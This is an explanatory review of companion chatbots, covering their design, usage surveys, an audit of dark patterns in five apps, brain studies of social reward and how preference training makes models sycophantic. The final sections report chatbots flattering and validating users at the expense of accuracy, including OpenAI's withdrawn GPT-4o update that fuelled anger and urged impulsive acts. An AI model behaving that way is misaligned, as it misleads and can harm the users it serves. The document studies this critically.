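# How companion chatbots use social cues: personalisation, apparent agency and constant availability

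## What companion chatbots are and what the apps contain

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system built for friendship, romance or emotional support, or one that people regularly use that way. The user usually talks to a named character, by text or voice, and returns to the same character day after day. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, contrasts this with a general assistant, which the user is done with once it answers a question. Replika, one of the earliest companion apps, dates from 2017. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, cite a count of 16 active apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025.

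These products produce many social cues, which are signals that people normally read as coming from another person, such as praise or a remembered detail. Most of these cues come from three features. Personalisation tailors the chatbot to one user through memory, traits the user chooses or an adapted style. Apparent agency is the impression that the chatbot has feelings, wishes and plans of its own, whether or not it does. Constant availability means that the chatbot replies immediately at any hour and also sends messages unprompted.

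### Dedicated apps and general assistants

Replika gives each user a single companion, which appears as an animated figure in a room that the user can furnish. Nomi also centres on a one-to-one relationship, though subscribers can create more characters. Character.AI offers a library of characters, and anyone can create one, according to a guide by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Since November 2025, users under 18 have not been able to hold open-ended conversations with the characters.

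Other people find company in a general assistant, sometimes without meaning to. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who began using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025, she and Theodore, a customised version of Anthropic's Claude, had declared their love for each other. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait.

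Researchers disagree about whether cases like hers belong in the same category. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, exclude general assistants, arguing that the companies behind them face different financial incentives. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, presents the opposite view from a Stanford workshop, that companionship is "a mode of use, not only a product category" and that the same dynamics can arise in any sufficiently capable chatbot. The broader definition is more useful for studying how users come to feel attached, where an app's marketing matters little. Explaining why a payment screen looks the way it does requires looking at the company's business, so the narrower definition works better for that.

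### How many people use them

The published user counts measure different things, so ranking the products by them would mislead. Replika reports more than 42 million users worldwide in 2026 but does not say how many still open the app. Active users can be far fewer than total users, and in 2023 the company reported 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers (Kahn, 2023, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*). Character.AI said in August 2025 that it had 20 million monthly active users (PYMNTS, *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With ‘AI Friends’*). Nomi's company says that more than a million people have tried its app. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in late 2025, but that number covers every purpose, not only companionship.

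Surveys give a better estimate of how many people use a chatbot for company. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. Four per cent said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Forty-four per cent used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.AI.

Three months later, a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), classed a far larger share, 27% of US adult internet users, as "AI companion users". The label covered anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Within that group, 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat. Those who had turned to one when lonely make up about 5% of US adult internet users, which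 is close to Pew's figure, so the difference between the surveys seems to come mainly from what they count. In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI. Those shares cover use of any kind, so they don't show which product people chose for company, but they make it likely that a good deal of companionship happens on general assistants.

Reported rates are much higher among teenagers. Rauh and colleagues cite a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly.

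### One message through a typical app

Companies disclose little about how their companion apps generate replies. AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a policy briefing from Trinity College Dublin, notes that the companies behind five popular apps do not disclose which language models they use, or how many. Replika stated in its 2023 terms that it hosted and trained its own models, while its March 2026 terms mention third-party ones. Nomi runs on an in-house model based on open-source models, according to Axios' *The AI boyfriend business is booming* (2024). Still, products built on language models tend to share the same basic design, and the visible features of these apps fit it.

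The app's software first places persona instructions in front of the user's message. They set out the name, temperament and history of the character the model should play, and how that character treats the user. On Nomi the user writes much of this as free text, and on Paradot, another companion app, a character comes with a job, a home city and a list of likes. These instructions contribute to personalisation because the user picks the traits, and to apparent agency because a character with a job and a home city seems to have a life to talk about.

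Next, the software searches its stored memories of the user and adds any that seem relevant, perhaps that the interview was on Tuesday and that the user had dreaded it. This is the second point at which the reply is personalised, and users often find it the more striking of the two.

The whole bundle then goes to the language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It builds its reply piece by piece. The reply might be, "I knew it! I've been thinking about you all day." The model produces this line because it is a likely thing for the character to say. Normally the model does no computing for a user between requests, so nothing in the system spent the day thinking about the interview. Much of the apparent agency in these products comes from lines like this.

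Filters may check the text going into the model, the text coming out, or both. They can also make the chatbot seem more like a person. The Banner reports that Nomi is designed to steer conversations about sexual violence or other crimes toward safer topics without breaking character, so the character seems to be changing the subject itself. If the user has voice or video switched on, the app then turns the finished text into speech or avatar movements, which add tone and facial expression. Replika's 2026 version has 3D avatars, voice conversations and live video calls.

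Constant availability comes from the sequence as a whole, which runs on servers, takes seconds and needs no human awake at the other end. With notifications, the chatbot can also write first, because a timer or some other trigger starts the sequence when the user has written nothing. Replika advertises a companion that "reaches out over time", and its chief executive, on Replika's own site, promises an AI "that sends you a poem, just because". An unprompted poem makes the chatbot available and also makes it look as if it had its own reason to write.

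At some point the user reaches a payment screen, which adds few social cues itself but determines who receives the others. Nomi's $99-a-year plan includes voice calls. On Paradot, one researcher saw that the app was creating memories, clicked to read them and found an offer to upgrade.

### Why people respond socially to machines

People were responding to much cruder programs in this way sixty years ago. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords, then used a template to turn parts of the sentence into a question or prompt, changing the pronouns so that "my boyfriend" became "your boyfriend". It also stored some phrases to use later when it found no keyword, a much simpler version of the memory in today's apps. Weizenbaum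 later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. This is an anecdote about one person, but it showed him that knowing how the program worked did not prevent the response.

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford tested whether findings from social psychology still held when a computer replaced one of the people. In one study, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who gave their ratings on the same machine were kinder to it than those who used a different machine or paper, much as people soften their criticism to someone's face. The participants did not believe that computers have feelings to hurt. Nass's group summarised such results as "computers are social actors" and attributed them to people applying well-practised social rules out of habit,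 without stopping to think. The psychologist Evelien Heyselaar later repeated the politeness experiment with desktop computers and did not find the effect. In her results, published in 2023, she suggested that it may hold only for technology that is still new to people.

*Interpersonalized Affordances* (Eom and Renner, 2026) points out that the Stanford experiments concerned automatic reactions in brief, isolated encounters, while users of companion chatbots deliberately build up a shared history over months or years. Its 20 interviewees had used companions for between four months and five years. Habit can explain a polite rating after one session, but it is a poor explanation of a relationship that someone keeps up on purpose.

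In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published a theory of when people are more or less likely to anthropomorphise, or attribute human qualities to something that is not human. They proposed one cause based on knowledge and two based on motivation. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge as a first guess about an unfamiliar thing, and do so more readily the more it looks or behaves like a person. They also want to understand and predict what goes on around them, and treating an erratic object as if it had intentions helps them do that. Finally, people who lack company look for it, which makes them quicker to see a mind in a pet or a gadget.

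Companion chatbots seem to meet all of these conditions. They produce fluent first-person speech, they are hard to predict in detail, and some of their users are lonely. This is an inference, since the theory is older than the products, but it would help explain how people can feel close to a program while knowing that it is one. Jaime Banks, who studies human–machine interaction at Syracuse University, told Newsday that chatbots "are giving off social cues", and told The Banner that she would not call the vast majority of users delusional. Muldoon and Parke describe this split with the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief", an automatic response that can conflict with what a person consciously believes.

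### Two senses of "exploit"

Critics often say that companion chatbots exploit people's social instincts. "Exploit" has two senses that are easy to confuse.

Exploiting a disposition can simply mean making use of it. Novelists exploit their readers' willingness to care about people who do not exist, and nobody blames them for it. Every companion chatbot must exploit social dispositions in this sense to work. But exploiting a person means taking advantage of them against their interests, as when an undertaker sells a grieving family a funeral they cannot afford.

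Muldoon and Parke mean the second. They argue that developers earn more when users stay longer and grow more attached, so a company can profit from prolonging the loneliness it claims to relieve. They acknowledge that the interests of company and user partly overlap, because people pay for things they value, but argue that these interests conflict when deeper attachment harms the user's wellbeing. This is a reasonable account of the incentive, but their work is theoretical and does not establish whether companies act on it or whether users end up worse off.

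Evidence that a chatbot triggers social responses shows how it works, but does not by itself show that it exploits users in the harmful sense. That would also require evidence that some feature harms users' interests and that the company gains from it.

### An audit of five popular apps

Rauh and colleagues, most of them based at Trinity College Dublin, have made the most detailed study of what the apps contain, looking in particular for dark patterns. Under the definition they adopt, a dark pattern is an interface that alters people's choices or manipulates the flow of information in a way that benefits the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, regardless of the designer's intent.

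The team listed more than 130 apps, kept those that explicitly simulate relationships and let users customise the character, and chose the five with the largest user bases: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. Character.AI was not among them. For each app, one researcher followed a script on a factory-reset Android phone and recorded the screen. In the first round, the researcher signed up and created a character. In the second, they went through the whole free version, opening every setting and sending a few messages. In the third, they bought some in-app currency, subscribed, tried the paid features and cancelled. The researcher also returned after 4 hours and after 25 hours away to see what the app had sent.

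The whole team annotated the first round to learn the method and fix unclear questions. In later rounds, two researchers annotated each app independently, then met to match up their notes. To improve coverage, they could include an item even if only one of them had spotted it. The final count was 276 dark patterns and 171 instances of anthropomorphism.

| App | Information flow | Choice architecture | Other dark patterns | All dark patterns | Anthropomorphism |
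|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 | 51 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 | 18 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 | 19 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 | 58 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 | 171 |

"Information flow" covers false, missing or delayed information, such as the claim that a character has "infinite" memory. "Choice architecture" covers how an app lays out options. More than half of those cases involved lopsided presentation, typically a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". The third group covers anything the team's questions had not anticipated. For example, HiWaifu plays a full-screen video ad each time the user opens a chat.

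The five apps contain similar numbers of dark patterns, from 50 to 63 each, but vary widely in anthropomorphism, with three times as many instances in Paradot as in Linky. Pressure to pay and to keep using the app looks close to standard in this market, while companies differ considerably in how human they make the character seem. These counts are rough, because an app with more screens has more places where instances can be found, and a misleading claim about a subscription counts the same as a badly placed button. Of the 171 instances of anthropomorphism, 61 implied that the character had inner states such as emotions or hunger, and 46 suggested it could act in the physical world, for instance by going out for coffee. The team traced 67 of the 171 to the interface and 84 to text or images from the model, and could not separate the two in the other 20.

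Annotators disagreed about 23 of the dark patterns and 5 of the instances of anthropomorphism. Some disputes were about whether a thank-you message after a purchase is manipulative, or whether a picture of a brain beside the word "memory" makes software seem too human. A more serious problem is that the definition requires harm to the user's welfare, but the annotators examined screens, not users. The 276 are therefore expert judgements that a design is of a harmful kind. The AI Accountability Lab, where several of the team work, concedes in its briefing that the effects on users are difficult to confirm, yet treats the presence of such designs as enough to show intent. An intent to raise spending is plausible, but it doesn't establish how the designs affect users.

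The team also compared its findings with reviews on Google's app store. For each behaviour, it read the 20 reviews of each app that matched best. Human-likeness came up in 22 favourable reviews and 16 unfavourable ones, and one Nomi user called it both "cool and creepy". The sample is tiny, but it is consistent with the idea that the same feature pleases some people and unsettles others.

The researchers used new accounts only briefly, so they could not observe how an app behaves after months of conversation, when it has stored more memories and the user has unlocked higher relationship levels. They also sent each app too few messages to characterise the underlying models. The results describe the apps as they were in November 2025. Replika, which had the most dark patterns of the five, has since replaced its app with what the company calls the first full rebuild in its history.

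## Social reward: what brain studies show and do not show

Social reward is the pleasure or motivating force of being noticed, approved of, understood or included by others. Neuroscientists have studied it for about two decades, mostly by scanning people's brains while other people praise them, judge them or keep them company. Fewer experiments use robots, avatars or computer opponents. No published study appears to have measured dopamine or activity in the brain's main reward region while someone used a companion chatbot, so claims about how these products affect the brain are based on studies of other situations.

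### The reward circuit

The reward circuit is a set of connected brain regions that respond to things an animal will work for. One of its main parts is the striatum, which lies deep beneath the cortex and helps to select and start movements. Its lower part, the ventral striatum, contains the nucleus accumbens, which features in most studies of reward. Neurons in two neighbouring areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, send fibres to the striatum and release dopamine there. The medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, also connects to the striatum, and its lower part seems to track how much something is worth to the person.

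Báez-Mendoza and Schultz (2013), in *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, define a reward as something that produces learning, approach and positive emotion. They treat social rewards, which include praise, pleasant touch and a good reputation, as like any others except that they occur in social settings. They describe an experiment that measured how much juice macaques would give up to see a picture of another monkey. The macaques chose between juice alone and juice with a picture. If a monkey has no preference between 1 ml of juice alone and 0.8 ml with the picture, the picture is worth 0.2 ml of juice to it. The male monkeys valued pictures of dominant males more than pictures of subordinate ones.

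Most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood. Active neurons draw in oxygen-rich blood over the next few seconds, so the scanner picks up a delayed and blurred signal of their activity. The scanner does not detect dopamine. Researchers subtract the activity in one condition from the activity in another and call the result a contrast. A contrast means little unless the reader knows what they subtracted.

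Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for inferring a mental state, such as feeling rewarded, from activity in a brain region. The psychologist Russell Poldrack explained in 2006 why such inferences are weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ventral striatum becomes active in 80% of tasks that people find rewarding and in 30% of tasks that they don't, and that half of all tasks are rewarding. Seeing activity there would then raise the probability that a task was rewarding from 50% to 73%. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish that the person felt pleasure. The ventral striatum also responds to surprise and to the chance of avoiding a loss.

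Two rewards can activate the same small cube of an fMRI image through different neurons, because each cube covers a very large number of them. Báez-Mendoza and Schultz describe recordings from single neurons in the striatum of monkeys doing the juice-and-picture task. The large majority of the neurons that responded to reward were selective for one type. Neurons in one part of the striatum responded more to the social reward and those in another part more to juice, although the direction of the animals' eye movements might explain this regional difference.

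### Reputation, self-disclosure and praise between people

The best-known comparison of social reward with money is *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (Izuma, Saito and Sadato, 2008). The researchers scanned 19 people, who won money in one task and learned in another that strangers thought well of them. Both rewards activated overlapping areas of the striatum. The researchers took this as support for a "common neural currency", meaning that the brain values very different rewards on one scale. The single-neuron recordings are a reason for caution, since a scan would also show an overlap if separate cells handled each reward.

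*Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward*, a study of psychosis, also found that social and monetary incentives both engaged the ventral striatum on both sides of the brain. But participants with a weaker response to the social reward had more severe problems with motivation and pleasure. According to the trial protocol *Alleviating negative symptoms in schizophrenia using a virtual reality-based therapy*, earlier research had linked such symptoms to the response to social rewards but not to money. Responses to the two kinds of reward can therefore relate differently to symptoms, even though both involve the same region.

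Companion chatbots ask users many questions about themselves, so experiments on self-disclosure are at least as relevant as those on praise. In *Disclosing information about the self is intrinsically rewarding* (2012), Diana Tamir and Jason Mitchell note that people devote 30 to 40% of their speech to telling others about their own experiences. The summary in NEJM Clinician describes two of their scanning experiments. In one, 78 people alternated between giving their own opinions and judging those of others. In the other, 117 people described either their own personality or that of the US president. Giving their own opinions produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens than considering other people's.

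Scientific American's *The Neuroscience of Everybody's Favorite Topic* explains that talking about oneself and talking to someone each added to the reward response, and that people showed part of it even without an audience. This suggests that a user could find it rewarding to tell a chatbot about their day without believing that anyone is listening. The experiments do not show whether a chatbot would also produce the extra response that comes with an audience. The pattern also appears in people younger than adults. *Self disclosure during adolescence* reports that reward regions were active during disclosure in 125 girls aged 10 to 13, and that intimate disclosures engaged several social and emotional regions more strongly.

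Likes on social media are closer to what an app provides than a stranger's opinion is. Dores, Peixoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Social Feedback Through the “Like” Feature on Brain Activity*, reviewed the scanning and EEG studies and found that likes activated the striatum and other reward regions. In one of those studies, people whose nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to positive feedback also used social media more intensively. A strong response could lead to heavy use, heavy use could strengthen the response, or something else about the person could cause both.

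The review is weak support for precise claims. It lists 11 studies with 504 participants in its abstract, but 12 with 537 in its results section. None of the studies reported calculating its sample size in advance, a serious gap in a field where small samples often produce exaggerated effects. One finding is relevant to chatbots. The amygdala and the lower medial prefrontal cortex responded more when the participant had a better opinion of the person giving the feedback, so the sender seems to matter as well as the message.

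In a 2023 brain-scanning study, Shotaro Fujiwara and colleagues in Japan found that the right nucleus accumbens was more active when people received sincere praise than when they received flattery. Participants received the praise after a visual search task. The sincere praise depended on how well they had done, while the flattery was positive regardless. If people respond to chatbots in the same way, a chatbot that praises everything should give its users less reward per compliment. It might still please them, because flattery can be less rewarding than sincere praise but more rewarding than no praise.

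### Prediction errors and unpredictable rewards

How rewarding something is also depends on what the person expected. A simple learning rule, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner developed for animal conditioning in the 1970s, captures this:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the reward a person expects, r is the reward they receive, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The prediction error, r − V, is positive when the reward is better than expected and negative when it is worse. Each time, V moves a fraction α of the way towards r.

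Suppose that a new user expects nothing from a chatbot (V = 0), that every reply is warm and worth 1, and that α is 0.2. The first three replies go like this:

| Reply | Expected (V) | Received (r) | Prediction error (r − V) | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.488 |

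After twenty warm replies the expectation is about 0.99, and the next warm reply brings almost no prediction error. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found a similar pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the burst came at the signal instead, and if the juice did not arrive, the neurons briefly stopped firing. In people, scans show that activity in the upper striatum tracks prediction errors about another player in a trust game, where one person invests money with another and waits to see how much comes back.

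Suppose that only half the replies are warm, at random. The user's expectation stays near 0.5, so a warm reply produces a prediction error of about +0.5 and a flat one an error of about −0.5. The errors persist because the user cannot tell which kind of reply is coming. Comparisons between apps and slot machines rest on this reasoning.

This is not enough to support those comparisons. The positive and negative errors cancel out on average, and the expected reward from the erratic chatbot is only half that from a reliably warm one. The rule does not predict that people will prefer the erratic chatbot or return to it more often. That part of the argument comes from behavioural experiments, in which animals rewarded only some of the time kept pressing a lever for longer after the rewards stopped than animals rewarded every time. The simple rule does not predict this persistence either.

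The idea that any of this applies to companion chatbots is a hypothesis. Some of their behaviour is unpredictable, such as the exact wording of a reply or the timing of an unprompted message. But their warmth is highly dependable, and the rule implies that dependable warmth soon stops being a surprise. To test the hypothesis, an experimenter would have to give one group less predictable replies than another while keeping the average warmth equal.

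### Liking and wanting

Prediction errors describe how people learn to expect a reward, not how much they enjoy it. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, distinguished the pleasure of an experience, which he called "liking", from the drive to seek it again, which he called "wanting".

Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking came from an unexpected result. In the late 1980s he and his colleagues, believing that dopamine produced pleasure, destroyed nearly all the dopamine fibres reaching the forebrains of rats. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the researchers put something sweet in their mouths, they licked their lips just as healthy rats do. In later experiments, extra dopamine made animals work harder for sugar without any sign that they enjoyed it more. Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting much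 more than liking. In 1993 he and Terry Robinson proposed that addictive drugs make the wanting system oversensitive, so that people can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it the same amount or less.

The phrase "a hit of dopamine" is therefore misleading when it is used to mean a moment of pleasure. The distinction between wanting something and enjoying it also limits what a brain scan can show, because activity in the ventral striatum could accompany either. Users of companion chatbots might feel a growing pull to open the app while enjoying the conversations less, a possibility that a month-long behavioural experiment has since tested.

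### Conversations with artificial partners

The experiment closest to a chatbot conversation used a robot head. Rauchbauer, Nazarian and colleagues (*Brain activity during reciprocal social interaction investigated using conversational robots*, 2019) scanned 21 people during one-minute live conversations, some with a person and some with the robot. Participants believed they were helping with marketing research and had to work out the message of an advertising campaign from its pictures. Talking to the person produced more activity than talking to the robot in the temporoparietal junction, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds, and in the hypothalamus and amygdala, which the team regarded as markers of social motivation. The medial prefrontal cortex showed no such difference.

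Chaminade and Spatola (2022), in *Perceived facial happiness during conversation correlates with insular and hypothalamus activity*, reanalysed these recordings of 24 participants. They used software to score how happy each partner's face looked during each conversation. Activity in the hypothalamus and parts of the right insula, a region that registers bodily states, rose with how happy the human partner looked, but not with how happy the robot looked.

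These results may not show whether people can catch happiness from machines, because the robot's smiles seldom had anything to do with the conversation. A person was secretly operating the robot, choosing ready-made answers on a tablet, and its facial expressions were mostly random movements meant to make it look natural. A person who smiled at random might not produce a response in the insula either. A companion chatbot's expressions of joy usually do fit what the user has just written, so the results may not apply to it. Chaminade and Spatola also chose in advance which brain regions to examine, and did not include the striatum.

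Other papers based on this experiment add less support than the same number of independent studies would. *Domain‐specific and domain‐general neural network engagement during human–robot interactions* analysed a public data set of 22 people that appears to come from the same recordings. De Castro Martins, Chaminade and Cavazza (2022) caution in *Causal Analysis of Activity in Social Brain Areas* that results from one robot head are limited to that agent.

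Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, do cover the reward circuit. *Brain bases of real-time social interaction* combined 33 studies with 733 participants that compared a human partner with a computer or robot. Two parts of the reward circuit, the ventral striatum and the lower medial prefrontal cortex, were among the regions consistently more active with the human. Such comparisons subtract one condition from the other, which assumes that social engagement can be added to an interaction without changing the rest of it. The researchers call this assumption "tenuous". They searched the literature in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, and the tasks they cite include rock-paper-scissors and games of catch.

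*Reduced engagement within social brain architecture* (2026), a meta-analysis of about 50 studies, is the newest synthesis. It found that social brain regions are less engaged with artificial agents than with people. All but one of the studies date from 2022 or earlier, so the machines in them are mostly old. In many, participants played economic games against a computer or looked at robots' faces and movements. Social brain regions may still respond to machines, since a comparison can show a large difference between a person and a machine even when both produce a response.

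How well people know their partner could matter as much as whether the partner is human. Báez-Mendoza and Schultz cite an experiment in which the striatum responded more when people shared winnings with a close friend than with a stranger, and more with a stranger than with a computer. *Social Closeness and Reward Sensitivity Enhance Corticostriatal Function* describes a similar game, in which a correct guess about a card won $10 to split with the partner shown on the screen. Participants rated wins and losses with friends as the most emotionally significant. In both experiments, participants had a shared history with the friend but not with the computer. A user who has talked to the same companion for two years does have a history with it, but nobody seems to have scanned such a user playing the game with their companion.

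### Romance and jokes

One recent study did involve romantic conversation with a language model. In *Falling in love with AI virtual agents*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 117 female students in China meet a male virtual character who was either more or less attractive. Some students read a fixed text, while others had a live conversation with the character. The live conversation increased romantic interest only when the character was attractive. In a second experiment, the team recorded the brain activity of 42 women with boyfriends as they recalled the virtual characters and their real partners.

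In *Brain scans shed light on why women develop romantic feelings*, an article on the news site PsyPost, Hedrih (2026) writes that the more interactive characters produced patterns "very similar" to those of real romantic love. The paper's abstract supports a narrower claim. It lists greater activity in several areas of the cortex, including those for touch, vision and planning, and less in the supramarginal gyrus, which helps people tell their own emotions from those of others. Earlier fMRI studies reviewed by Báez-Mendoza and Schultz found activity in the striatum and the ventral tegmental area when people looked at pictures of their partners, but the abstract lists neither region.

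Their absence may simply reflect the imaging method, which neither the abstract nor Hedrih's article names. A list of only cortical areas would fit functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the scalp and cannot reach the striatum. *Agency Perception and Brain Synchrony* (2024) used fNIRS to study people playing a simulated tennis game with artificial partners. If the experiment used fNIRS, it could not have detected a response in the striatum. The women were also remembering the character, so the recordings do not show their brain activity while they talked to it.

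Humour is one of the few social cues that researchers have tested by presenting identical material as coming from either a human or an AI. In *A funny companion*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp with millisecond timing. A fixed program showed the same 90 puns to 57 native speakers of Mandarin, who read each set-up, guessed the punchline and then saw it. One group thought that the jokes came from an AI companion and had chatted with a GPT-4 chatbot for three minutes beforehand. The other group thought that a person was typing the jokes.

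The two groups found the jokes about equally funny, but their brain responses differed. In the group with the supposed AI, the puns produced a smaller N400, a wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and grows when the word is hard to fit into its context. They also produced a larger late positive potential, a slower wave that tends to grow with emotional significance. Rao and colleagues had predicted both differences. They suggest that people expect little from a machine's jokes, make less effort to resolve the puns and then react more strongly when the jokes work.

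If that is right, the larger late wave is partly surprise and should shrink, as prediction errors do, when someone gets used to a funny chatbot. The equal funniness ratings also make the wave hard to interpret as extra enjoyment. The experiment shows that believing a joke comes from an AI changes how the brain processes it, even when people find it just as funny. Scalp EEG cannot isolate activity in the striatum, so the experiment provides no evidence about that region.

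### Do chatbots cause "dopamine loops"?

Popular accounts describe a dopamine loop in which a chatbot's reply releases dopamine, which makes the user want another reply and write again. The weakest version of this claim, that dopamine plays some part, is almost certainly true, because dopamine is involved in nearly everything that people learn to repeat. For the same reason, it does not distinguish chatbots from other activities. Few people think of giving to charity or watching someone else succeed as hard to stop, yet Báez-Mendoza and Schultz report that both also raise activity in the striatum.

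There is no direct evidence that chatbots trigger the release of unusual amounts of dopamine, or that this release causes compulsive use. The human studies make it plausible that receiving approval from a chatbot and disclosing personal information to it engage the reward circuit. Studies comparing human and machine partners suggest that an artificial partner may engage it less than a person does. Neither group of studies followed people over months of using a companion chatbot.

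Two recent papers do not supply the missing evidence, although they may appear to. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) recorded brain activity during conversation with an AI, but it concerns mental effort and agreement, not social reward. *Decoding Neural Emotion Patterns through Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that human text "showed greater engagement" of the ventral tegmental area than chatbot text. The researchers calculated those activations from the words using a language model and did not measure anyone's brain activity.

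A proper test would use fMRI to scan regular users while they exchange live messages with their own companion chatbot. The same users would also receive comparable messages from an unfamiliar chatbot and from a friend, plus neutral messages to control for reading and typing. Researchers could vary the warmth and predictability of the replies to check whether activity in the striatum follows the size of the prediction error. They would have to fix the sample size and regions of interest beforehand.

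That would still not measure dopamine. Positron emission tomography (PET) can do so indirectly, using a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for the same receptors, so less tracer binds when more dopamine is present. Because a scan takes many minutes, it could compare a whole conversation with a rest period but could not pick out the response to a single reply. Researchers could also change dopamine signalling with a drug and see whether the response to the chatbot changes. *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression* applies this method to ordinary rewards. Among the 48 patients in its fMRI analysis, the ventral striatum's response to the prospect of a large reward differed between those taking pramipexole, which stimulates dopamine receptors, and those taking a placebo.

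To show a loop, researchers would also have to follow people over time. They could randomly assign new users to a companion chatbot or an equally enjoyable activity for several weeks, record how often each person came back unprompted, and scan everyone before and after. The schizophrenia trial protocol has much of this design, with random assignment and scans before and after treatment using monetary and social tasks. A similar trial with a chatbot in place of the therapy could show whether the response to the companion grew, whether the response to other people shrank, and whether either change predicted who found it hard to stop.

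## Approval and empathy: how models learn to give them and how people receive them

A language model trained only to predict text will continue an insult as readily as a compliment. Models learn to praise and comfort people largely through later training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. Developers first train the model on examples of ideal replies, written by people or by existing models. They then have it answer prompts, score its answers, and adjust it to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Some of those scores depend on what people like, and people tend to like replies that approve of them.

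### From comparisons to a score

The usual way to obtain such scores starts with comparisons. A rater, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user, sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Nobody can compare every reply a chatbot might write, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each reply a score, r, and the gap between two scores gives a probability:

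P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as reply a's score rises further above the other reply's. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

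Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has refused to go to his sister's wedding because she seated him far from the family. One reply says that he is protecting himself and that this takes strength. Another says that the seating must have hurt, but that he may regret missing the day. If the reward model scores the first reply at 1.2 and the second at 0.7, the gap is 0.5, and the formula predicts that about 62% of raters will prefer the first, validating reply.

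### How training enlarges a small preference

A chatbot that matched the raters' preferences would validate the brother 62% of the time. Training it for high scores pushes it to validate him more often than that, because the validating reply always scores higher.

Developers usually limit this with a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour. If the penalty has strength β, training that runs to completion multiplies the odds of reply a over reply b by e^(gap/β). The table shows the result for a chatbot that initially wrote the two replies equally often.

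| Penalty (β) | Odds multiplied by | Validating replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 99% |

With a weak penalty, the frank reply almost disappears, although more than a third of raters preferred it. The bias can also spread to other topics. A reward model that has learned to score "that takes strength" highly may also reward the phrase in a reply to a user who says she has stopped taking her medication.

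Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found it in five leading assistants. They also analysed comparisons that developers had used for training and found that, other things being equal, raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

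### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, and it finished the next day. Late on 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the withdrawn model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

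OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it gave a fuller account of the likely mechanism. ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, weighted differently, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

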